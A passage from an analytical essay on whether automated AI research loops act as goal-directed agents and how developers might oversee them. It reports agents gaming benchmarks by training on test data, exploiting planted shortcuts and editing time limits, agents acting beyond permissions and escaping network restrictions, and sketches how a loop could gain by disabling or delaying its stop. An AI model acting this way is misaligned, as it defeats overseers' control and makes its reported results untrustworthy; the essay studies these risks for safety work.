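The researchers describe this informally as the reasoning "If I'm cooperating, then I was probably cooperating on the last time-step", but no learner has to reason this way, because the correlation between successive moves is enough. That correlation can produce cooperation even without an outer loop. A standard method called Q-learning, also set to ignore future rewards, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it an artificial first memory and fixed its starting state.

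The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next, so cooperating no longer gives it an advantage over its rivals. In most conditions, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. With ten learners and an interval of one step, they still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

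Context swapping is close to a mechanism intervention because it changes what a learner gains by cooperating. The population mostly stops cooperating in response, so the causal-model definition supports treating the population and its outer loop as a system that adapts to increase its reward. The intentional stance also predicts the change if we ascribe a desire for reward to that system. But the rule "copy the learners that score best" predicts it just as well and also explains why population size and interval length matter.

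MEG gives a less clear result here. A learner that always cooperates gets 1 bit per choice whether the supposed goal is long-run reward or present reward, because reliably choosing the option with less present reward also earns 1 bit. The two scores differ only if MEG's optional minus sign for doing worse than chance is used.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, training 20 recommenders in each trial. In this experiment, the outer loop only copied the more accurate recommenders over the less accurate ones and did not tune any settings.

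With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed sooner and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically until one type dominated. The outer loop increased these shifts only among recommenders with accuracy above about 60 per cent, and reduced them among less accurate ones. The simulation's rules made some shift inevitable, so the experiment can show that selection may amplify such shifts, but not how large the effect would be on a real site.

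Context swapping didn't help on the news site. The copies of the audience drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one might not suit the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and it made no significant difference to the shift when there was one. An outer loop that refills its held-out data from its own users could have the same problem.

### Research loops that edit code

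A language-model research loop can raise its score in more unintended ways because it writes code. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early example, in a system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers about them. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself, creating so many processes that a person had to intervene. In another, its saved copies of a model took up nearly a terabyte.

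*AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the time limit as two hours. It calls the attempts to run for longer "sneaky" and includes the relaunching among them, while the original paper presents the relaunching as an unexpected result of weak safeguards. Neither paper gives a rate for the edits to the time limit, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports only that they happened "sometimes".

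Someone who assumed the system wanted to finish its experiments would have predicted that it would edit the time limit. But programmers often respond to a timeout by raising the limit, and a language model could have learned this habit from their code. The terabyte of saved models served no obvious goal and looks more like carelessness. Applying the causal-model definition would require comparing these runs with ones in which a longer limit didn't help. If the system still extended the limit, habit would be the better explanation.

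### How often it happens in automated post-training

Post-training turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents ten hours on one graphics processor to post-train a small model and raise its score on a given benchmark. A full set of 28 runs paired each of four small models with each of seven benchmarks, and the researchers repeated the set three times for the leading agents. The rules prohibited training on the test questions, changing the evaluation program and submitting a different model. Another language model checked each run for violations.

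In an extended round of evaluation, the checker flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five of the newly added agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 cases in 84 runs, or about 14 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. In some cases the agent used the test data directly, and in others it wrote training examples that closely followed the test. Kimi K2.5, also one of the five, submitted a ready-made model in one run after its own attempts had failed. These rates are approximate because the checker may have missed some violations and wrongly flagged other runs.

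Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding unintended ways to raise their score, but their evidence for this is weak. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score, 23.2 per cent, and the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 per cent and had no flags.

The difference between these two agents probably comes from their language models or from the software that connects the models to the computer, not from the structure of the loop. Both agents had the same task, score and time limit, and a selection rule that kept high scorers would have favoured violations equally in both. If we ascribe goals here, it makes more sense to ascribe them to the language model inside the loop than to the loop itself, and our account of them has to include how much weight the model gives to the rules as well as to the score.

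Some violations may have been mistakes. One benchmark's test questions were in a public dataset under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to identify them as test questions. In another run, the same agent noted that the rules allowed access to an outside model only for scoring, but hours later used that access to write training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the agent. If so, the intentional stance would explain the violation as a change in the agent's beliefs. The rule's absence from the model's input explains it equally well, without reference to beliefs or desires.

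Agents can also raise their scores within the rules while hardly improving the model's knowledge. Raw models often give answers in the wrong format, so one scored 8.5 per cent on a test where random guessing would get 25 per cent. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers could raise the average from 7.5 to around 30 per cent. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, found that agents on the same benchmark worked on its format mostly at the start of a run. The designers might well accept such gains, but a user would be wrong to read the rising score as growing knowledge.

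### Tasks with a planted shortcut

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured unintended ways of raising a score more directly, by building shortcuts into the data. As in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, agents could score higher in two ways, and the researchers knew in advance which one was unintended. They gave seven language-model agents small prediction tasks with a public test set and withheld a second test set on which the shortcut would fail.

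In one task, several rows of data came from the same source, such as one device. The number to predict was

(a part that depends on the measurements) + (a fixed offset for that device) + noise

In one task, the answer combined a part that an agent could learn honestly with an offset for each device. The agent could also look up each device's average, which included the offset. This worked well on the public test, which used the same devices as the training data, but not on the hidden test, which used new ones. In a second task, the training data contained near-copies of the test rows. In a third, the answers were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably do better than 50 per cent.

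Two language models judged whether each final solution exploited the task, and Prasad and colleagues averaged their verdicts:

| Runs | Share judged to exploit the task |
|---|---|
| All | 57.1% |
| Without a warning against shortcuts | 60.2% |
| With a warning | 54.0% |
| Repeated devices | 82.5% |
| Near-copies | 72.5% |
| Coin flips | 16.3% |

The rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates didn't change significantly when the researchers ran two of the agents in different software, which suggests that the differences come from the language models.

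These percentages include more than deliberate cheating, because the judges also had to count ordinary optimisation that ended with a solution that did well on the public test and badly on the hidden one. A fixed search could produce such a solution if its list of models included one that used the device as an input, because that model would get the best public score and the search would keep it. The figure for coin flips may understate rule-breaking. Agents often read the public answers and used them to compare models, which their instructions prohibited, but the judges did not count this if the final solution was clean.

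Other results are harder to explain by selection alone. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent with a written warning, which wouldn't affect a fixed search. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3, while the changes for the other four were not statistically significant. In the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents nearly always wrote something showing awareness of the shortcut. In about a third of its flagged runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the solution anyway.

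The assumption that these agents wanted a high public score would have predicted much of this, including that agents submitted solutions despite doubting them. It is less helpful for predicting which agents would respond to the warning. The rate also fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7 per cent with 100 rows to 47.9 per cent with 100,000, perhaps because more data makes an honest solution easier to find. We would expect this if agents weigh the shortcut against an honest solution, but the pattern didn't hold for the task with repeated devices. A stricter causal test would keep the device labels but remove the offsets. The shortcut would then look the same without raising the score, and an agent that pursued the score should learn to stop using it.

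Prasad and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on whether the loop's set-up affects cheating. They ran autoresearch, an open-source research loop, a few times and found no cheating, even when they pressured the agents or set unattainable targets. But when they removed four explicit prohibitions from PostTrainBench, agents cheated in four of five runs. In another small comparison, agents cheated in two of three runs when they were not told to log their experiments, and in none of three when they were.

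The researchers attribute the good behaviour in autoresearch to clear instructions and a strict experimental procedure. But the instructions for the planted-shortcut tasks followed the autoresearch format, including the log, and agents still exploited the shortcut in more than half of those tasks. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not lower the rate, which was 56.3 per cent with the request and 55.6 per cent without it. The procedure may matter less than whether an easy shortcut is available, although the software didn't enforce the procedure in these tasks.

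Later systems block some of the unintended ways to raise the score. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) cites PostTrainBench as its reason for adding safeguards, and its main system can train only from the assigned model. We therefore could not infer from an absence of model substitutions whether the language model would have made one if it could.

### A loop that gave up a rising score

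A loop can also turn away from a score that has stopped being informative. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe a loop at Amazon that post-trained a model with 30 billion parameters for a public competition in logical puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight copies of a language-model agent tried different changes to the same starting code. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search policy for the next round. The loop had both an internal score and a score from the competition's public leaderboard:

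| Round | Best internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the loop greatly improved the model's internal score on equation puzzles, which had looked like its main weakness, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the loop gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. The next search policy was therefore to look for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score. The final model came eighth among about 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human entry.

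The internal score had stopped tracking the leaderboard, although nobody had tampered with it, much as a validation score can stop tracking quality in an overtuned search. Shi and colleagues consider the loop's response a discovery because the loop "changed what counted as evidence" instead of optimising within a fixed frame. But people had already specified, in rules the loop could not edit, that the leaderboard was authoritative and that the gap between the two scores should be watched. The loop did work out for itself which kind of puzzle was misleading and what to change.

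The causal-model definition fits this behaviour if the leaderboard score is the utility and the internal score is only a guide to it. A loop that pursued the internal score for its own sake would have continued with the changes from round three. But a programmed rule could produce a similar reversal. The loop in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), for example, is built to change what it measures whenever progress plateaus.

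The evidence from A-Evolve-Training is also limited. It comes from a single campaign that no one has repeated, and the gain after the reversal was one point on the leaderboard. Because the loop used the leaderboard score after every round, selection could slightly inflate that score too. If the leaderboard had also stopped tracking reasoning ability, the loop would have had no third score to reveal it.

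## What follows for alignment if the loop is, or is not, an agent

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Much of the work on it tests trained models, so a developer might think an outer loop is safe as long as every model it produces passes. One argument for checking the loop as well goes like this:

1. A loop that meets the criterion for agency keeps pursuing its score when conditions change.
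2. The score differs from what the designers want.
3. A system that pursues a score will use whatever effective means lie within its reach.
4. So the loop needs safety checks of its own, beyond the checks on its models.

Tests of finished models can miss problems because a loop acts before there is a finished model to test. The AI Scientist, for instance, kept relaunching itself during its experiments. A loop can also make the tests less reliable by using them to choose between models. Suppose eight models each break a safety rule on 2 per cent of prompts. The loop tests each on 500 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest violations. Measured rates vary by chance, and the lowest of the eight will average a little over 1 per cent, so the chosen model looks much safer than it is. A fresh test would correct this, but developers won't know they need one unless they know the loop used the first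 test to choose the model.

### How well the criteria support the argument

The four criteria differ greatly in how much they support the claim that a loop will keep pursuing its score when conditions change. Feedback control supports it least, since even the thermostat with the rewired heater meets that criterion.

The intentional stance supports the claim only as far as its predictions have held up under similar changes. The running example's record, for instance, provides little evidence about problems where good candidates usually start slowly.

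MEG has the same limitation. Suppose the loop's code stays the same, but its early-stopping rule now drops the best candidate on half of all problems instead of a tenth. The loop's MEG for finding the best of the eight falls from 2.25 bits to about 0.6 bits per problem.

The causal-model definition gives the best support for expecting a loop to adapt, because its test involves changing the conditions. But a loop can pass and still adapt badly to most changes. A developer could combine this test with MEG by changing the training data or the evaluation program, giving the loop time to adapt, and measuring MEG again. That would show whether the loop adapts and how much of its success remains.

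There is good evidence, including the overtuned searches and the planted shortcuts, that scores differ from what designers want. However hard the loop pursues its score, this difference does harm only if the loop can reach options whose order by score differs from the designers' order of preference.

The claim that a loop will use "whatever effective means" is the weakest step, and none of the four criteria implies it. A search over learning rates can pass the causal test, but it can't edit its evaluation program because it can only propose learning rates. A language model can propose almost any edit but may decline to. The agents in PostTrainBench differed in how often they broke the same rules.

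A loop that pursues its score will tend to use effective ways to raise it that its search rule can find, unless something else in the system counts against them. This tendency is enough to justify checking the loop for faults, even if the developer isn't sure there are any.

### Paths from the loop's choices to its score

Causal diagrams offer a way to work out where to look. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and others define an instrumental control incentive, which is roughly a reason to influence something because doing so affects the agent's utility. Let X be a variable such as the evaluation program, and let X_d be the state X would be in if the agent made decision d. The agent has the incentive if, whichever optimal policy it follows, there is some d for which

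expected utility with X replaced by X_d ≠ expected utility

In the replacement, the agent's actual decision stays the same and only X changes.

Suppose that a research loop's current script scores 80. The loop can improve the script, which would raise the score to 86, or rewrite the evaluation program to report 100. If only the score matters, rewriting the program is optimal. But if the loop chose to rewrite the program and the program stayed as it would have been had the loop improved the script instead, the score would be 80 rather than 100. The loop therefore has an incentive to control the program. If the loop cannot change the program, the program is the same for every decision, so holding it fixed makes no difference to the score. The incentive then disappears, and the loop's best option is to improve the script.

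The graph test doesn't require any of these numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. For example, a loop that can extend its time limit has no incentive to do so if its models stopped improving long before the limit.

For an outer loop, the relevant paths run through the following parts:

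- **The evaluation program.** A path exists if the loop can edit the program, or if the training script can alter the program while both are running. A developer can close it by running the evaluation on a separate machine that the loop can't write to.
- **The test data.** A path exists if the loop can edit the data. It can also run outside the computer, as it does when a recommender changes its readers and their later clicks become the next test set.
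- **The compute budget.** A path exists if the loop can change its time limit or launch extra jobs, and more computing would raise the score. Enforcing the limit from outside closes it.

Write-protecting the test data doesn't stop a loop from training on the answers, because the loop can copy them without changing them. *Agent Incentives* has a separate concept for this, a response incentive, which concerns whether an agent's decision should depend on a variable. To remove this incentive, the developer has to hide the answers. Even then, each score reveals a little about them, which is how random search can overtune without access to the answers.

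The loop is useful only if its choices affect the model and the model affects the score, so that path has to stay open. The graph test therefore identifies places to inspect, which are not necessarily faults. An incentive to control something also need not be an incentive to corrupt it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) also counts the utility that an agent would lose by losing control. For example, a loop whose careless edits could crash the evaluation program has an incentive to keep that program working.

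An earlier version of the theory, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), explains why the definition covers only variables that the agent can influence. The aim was for incentives to predict behaviour, and an agent can't act on the value of a change it has no way to make. If an engineer gives an outer loop permission to install software that the evaluation program uses, the loop gains an incentive it didn't have before, even though its search rule and score are the same. A developer would therefore have to repeat the graph test whenever permissions change.

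The test is also reliable only if the diagram is accurate. *Agent Incentives* shows that leaving out a real arrow between a variable and the utility gives the wrong answer about incentives. Engineers may think they have removed an arrow that is still there. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of such a case at OpenAI, where an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

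Whether a causal diagram shows an incentive also depends on the level it describes. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Krueger and colleagues, each learner optimised only its present reward. A diagram of the inner loop, where one learner makes one move, shows no incentive to cooperate because no path runs from that move through the next round to the learner's utility. A diagram of the whole population has such a path, because the outer loop copied learners that had benefited from earlier cooperation.

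### When a loop would have reason to avoid a stop

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many different final goals give a system the same intermediate goals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. This applies to an outer loop only if stopping the loop would lower the score it pursues and its choices can affect whether it is stopped. In the diagram, a path must run from the loop's choices through the stop to the score.

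Suppose a loop's best score so far is 86, and its expected score is 88 if it runs to the end of its campaign. There is an even chance that the operator will stop it now, so its expected final score is 87. The loop could disable the stop, but this would use up one trial and lower the final score by 0.1. Its expected score would then be 87.9, which is 0.9 higher than if it left the stop in place. A loop that plans only one trial ahead would gain nothing by disabling the stop, and it would lose the trial. A loop that plans over the whole campaign but can change only learning rates would gain from disabling the stop but has no way to do so.

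A stopping rule can accidentally give a loop influence over when it stops, even if the loop has no access to the software that stops it. Many engineers stop a search after a set number of trials without improvement, say ten. Under this rule, a loop that planned ahead and knew of two improvements could submit one now and the other nine trials later, which would restart the count and give it more time to search. Stopping after a fixed total number of trials would remove this reason to delay an improvement.

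It is hard to tell how far ahead a language-model research loop plans, because nobody sets a horizon for the language model as they might for a simple search, and the log can carry a plan from one session to the next. Even a short horizon in the code doesn't guarantee that loops will stop when they are meant to. If operators ran many loops and kept copying those with the highest final scores, they might favour loops that happened to keep running past their stopping points, even if none had planned to.

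OpenAI has moved one mechanism for stopping research jobs out of those jobs' control. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that the company announced in November. Whenever a research job needs output from a model, the inference software that generates the output checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. OpenAI put the mechanism in the inference software because research code changes too often to host critical protections, a reason that applies especially well to a loop that rewrites its own code.

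Control Room also denies every request if the service goes down. A loop that crashed it would lose its own supply of model output, so crashing it would be a poor way to keep running. However, the mechanism covers only work that needs model output. A search that used a formula to tune a small image classifier would need a different way to stop it.

### Selection can do harm without an agent

Someone could accept the case for separate checks and still think that agency is irrelevant. Random search overtunes without a plan, and population-based training produced cooperation that no learner was aiming for. If selection for a high score can produce these results by itself, developers should worry about how many candidates the loop tries, how noisy the score is and how often the loop copies high-scoring candidates, and deciding whether to call the loop an agent would only delay them.

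This is a good objection to the argument's first step, but it makes the conclusion easier to reach, because a loop without goals would also need its own checks. The objection leaves out that selection can only keep what something has proposed. Suppose an exploit requires ten particular edits, with eight options for each, and the score rises only once all ten are in place. Random proposals would find the combination about once in a billion attempts. If each correct edit raised the score, selection could keep them one at a time and finish after about 80 trials on average. A language model that understood the evaluation program could make all ten edits in its first attempt.

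The remedies also differ. New held-out data and repeated measurements reduce the gains from lucky scores, but they don't stop a system that can rewrite the measurement. A written warning substantially reduced GPT-5.4's use of planted shortcuts, but it has no effect on random search. A developer therefore has to know whether the proposals come from a system that can plan and follow instructions, whether or not she calls it an agent.

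### Building research from bounded parts

Another response is to avoid building an agent. K. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that automated AI research can develop as a collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with bounded resources. He grants that people can build agents with broad, long-term goals, but he thinks advanced AI, including AI that improves AI, doesn't require them. In an outer loop, one service might propose experiments, another train the models, and a third evaluate them, with each stopping once it delivers its result.

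The proposal has advantages. People can test a narrow service more thoroughly than a system that does everything, and a service that proposes experiments doesn't need permission to edit the evaluation program. If the services keep no memory between tasks, it is also harder for one of them to carry out a long plan.

But bounded services can form an unbounded loop, much as the log lets a research loop continue after any one session of its language model ends. If one service's output automatically becomes the next one's input, and a score determines what is kept, the whole system can pass the causal test even if no single service does. Developers who adopt Drexler's design would still need to check the connections between the services, especially any shared memory.

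Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict the world without acting to achieve goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would allow for uncertainty. In an outer loop, the Scientist AI could estimate how likely each experiment is to succeed, and a person could decide which to run.

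If a program runs whichever experiment has the best predicted outcome, the combined system closely resembles model-based search, which passes the causal test. A non-agentic predictor can therefore become part of an agent when someone connects its answers to actions. Having a person decide which experiments to run keeps prediction separate from action but gives up the full automation that made the loop useful.

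Bengio and colleagues also propose using the predictor as a guardrail that would block an action if the estimated probability of harm were too high. For a research loop, the threshold must account for the number of trials. If each of 1,000 trials carried an independent 1 per cent risk of tampering with the evaluation, at least one case of tampering would be almost certain. Keeping the risk for the whole run below 1 per cent would require a limit of about one in 100,000 per trial. It would be hard to verify that a predictor was accurate at probabilities this small.

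Competition could undermine either design. thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people will turn tools into agents, and remove humans from the loop once they no longer contribute, because giving AI more autonomy works better locally. The experiments on research loops lend this some support. Ning and colleagues' loop seemed to do worse without its log, so a company that removed such memory for safety might fall behind one that kept it.

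More freedom doesn't always produce better results. In experiments by Yu, Song and colleagues, a language model did better when a statistical model and a formula chose which of its proposals to test than when it chose for itself. Agents that act without permission can also be bad products. According to the report thezvi quotes, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and was less honest about what it had done. Competition probably favours loops that learn from their results, but it gives developers less reason to let them choose their own permissions.

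### Limits on what the loop can reach

A third response is that a loop's permissions matter more than whether it counts as an agent. A search that can output only a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1 can't break into another computer even if it meets every criterion for agency, while a badly written script with broad permissions can do a lot of damage even if it meets none. Permissions are also easier to inspect than goals. An engineer can list the files a program may write to, but testing for its goals might take dozens of campaigns.

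This seems right for simple searches, and there is little reason to measure their goal-directedness before setting limits. With language models, the limits have to hold even if the system looks for ways around them. OpenAI reached a similar view after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing, or running a program in a restricted environment, isn't enough by itself for highly capable models.

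The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and disconnects their computing clusters from the network. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are not supposed to contact. Such tests make sense only if the system inside might search for a way out. A developer who considers only what the loop can reach would still need to know how well the loop can find paths that are missing from the diagram.

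### What each view would have a developer check

The views agree on much of what a developer should inspect but ask different questions about it:

| | If the loop is an agent | If selection does the harm | If the parts are bounded | If reach matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Metric** | Can the loop raise it without a better model? | How much of the gain survives on new data? | Does each part have its own test? | Can the loop write to the evaluator or its data? |
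| **Permitted actions** | Which ones affect the score by an unintended path? | How many candidates does it try, and how varied are they? | Does each part do only one task? | What can it reach in practice? |
| **Horizon** | Will it accept a lower score now for a higher one later? | How often does it copy the winners? | What carries over from one task to the next? | How long do its permissions last? |
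| **Stopping rule** | Can its choices affect the stop? | Does it tend to stop on a lucky score? | Does each part end when it delivers? | Does the stop work from outside the loop? |
| **Who may change the objective** | Can the loop influence them? | What decides which changes survive? | Does a person approve new connections? | Who holds the permission? |

The last row depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. If the loop writes the reports that people rely on when they decide whether to change the metric, its choices can affect the score through those people's decisions.

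### Safety cases for training

Developers could set out their answers in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case can also cover an unfinished system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts training as part of development.

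OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover many of the items in the table, but they concern the model in training more than the process that selects which models to train.

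On the metric, OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review the training data and repair faulty tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines also recommend tuning the graders, which score the model's work, to penalise attempts to exploit a task. The graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training might then reward a model for leaving its bad intentions out of that reasoning, and monitors would have less evidence to work with. These measures address selection because they change what training reinforces, whether or not the model has a goal.

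The guidelines address permitted actions by calling for stronger sandboxes and for tests of every service the model could touch during training, including stored copies of web pages. They address stopping by calling for a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. None of the guideline headings that thezvi lists concerns the horizon, so a developer worried about long-term planning would have to add that check.

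卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI wants people to review a case. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a newly discovered security flaw, could invalidate the case. Besides the leaders' vetoes, an automated outer loop would need a rule about who may change its score once it has started.

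One guideline applies to loops that build on their own results. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects. In Athanor's shared pool, a fault in one early model could spread to many later ones, and deleting the early model wouldn't remove the fault from them.

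By November, OpenAI required researchers to link every research job that involves agentic use of a model to an approved safety case, according to Raj. A language-model research loop at the company would presumably fall under this rule. A population-based search that tuned ordinary image classifiers would not, even though it passes the causal test. The rule depends on a job's components rather than on a criterion of agency, which makes it much easier to apply. But a separate safety case for each training run might miss an effect that arises between runs, such as the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma experiment.

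*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This is close to what the graph test examines, but it concerns the trained model rather than the outer loop. Apollo will publish its findings, and OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

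thezvi also doubts that even the full set of guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One criticism is that an attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Suppose a research loop tries to edit its evaluation program, and the file permissions prevent it. Its score is unaffected, so a developer who monitors only the results would have nothing to investigate. If the loop is an agent, the failed edit is evidence of what it would do if someone later widened its permissions.
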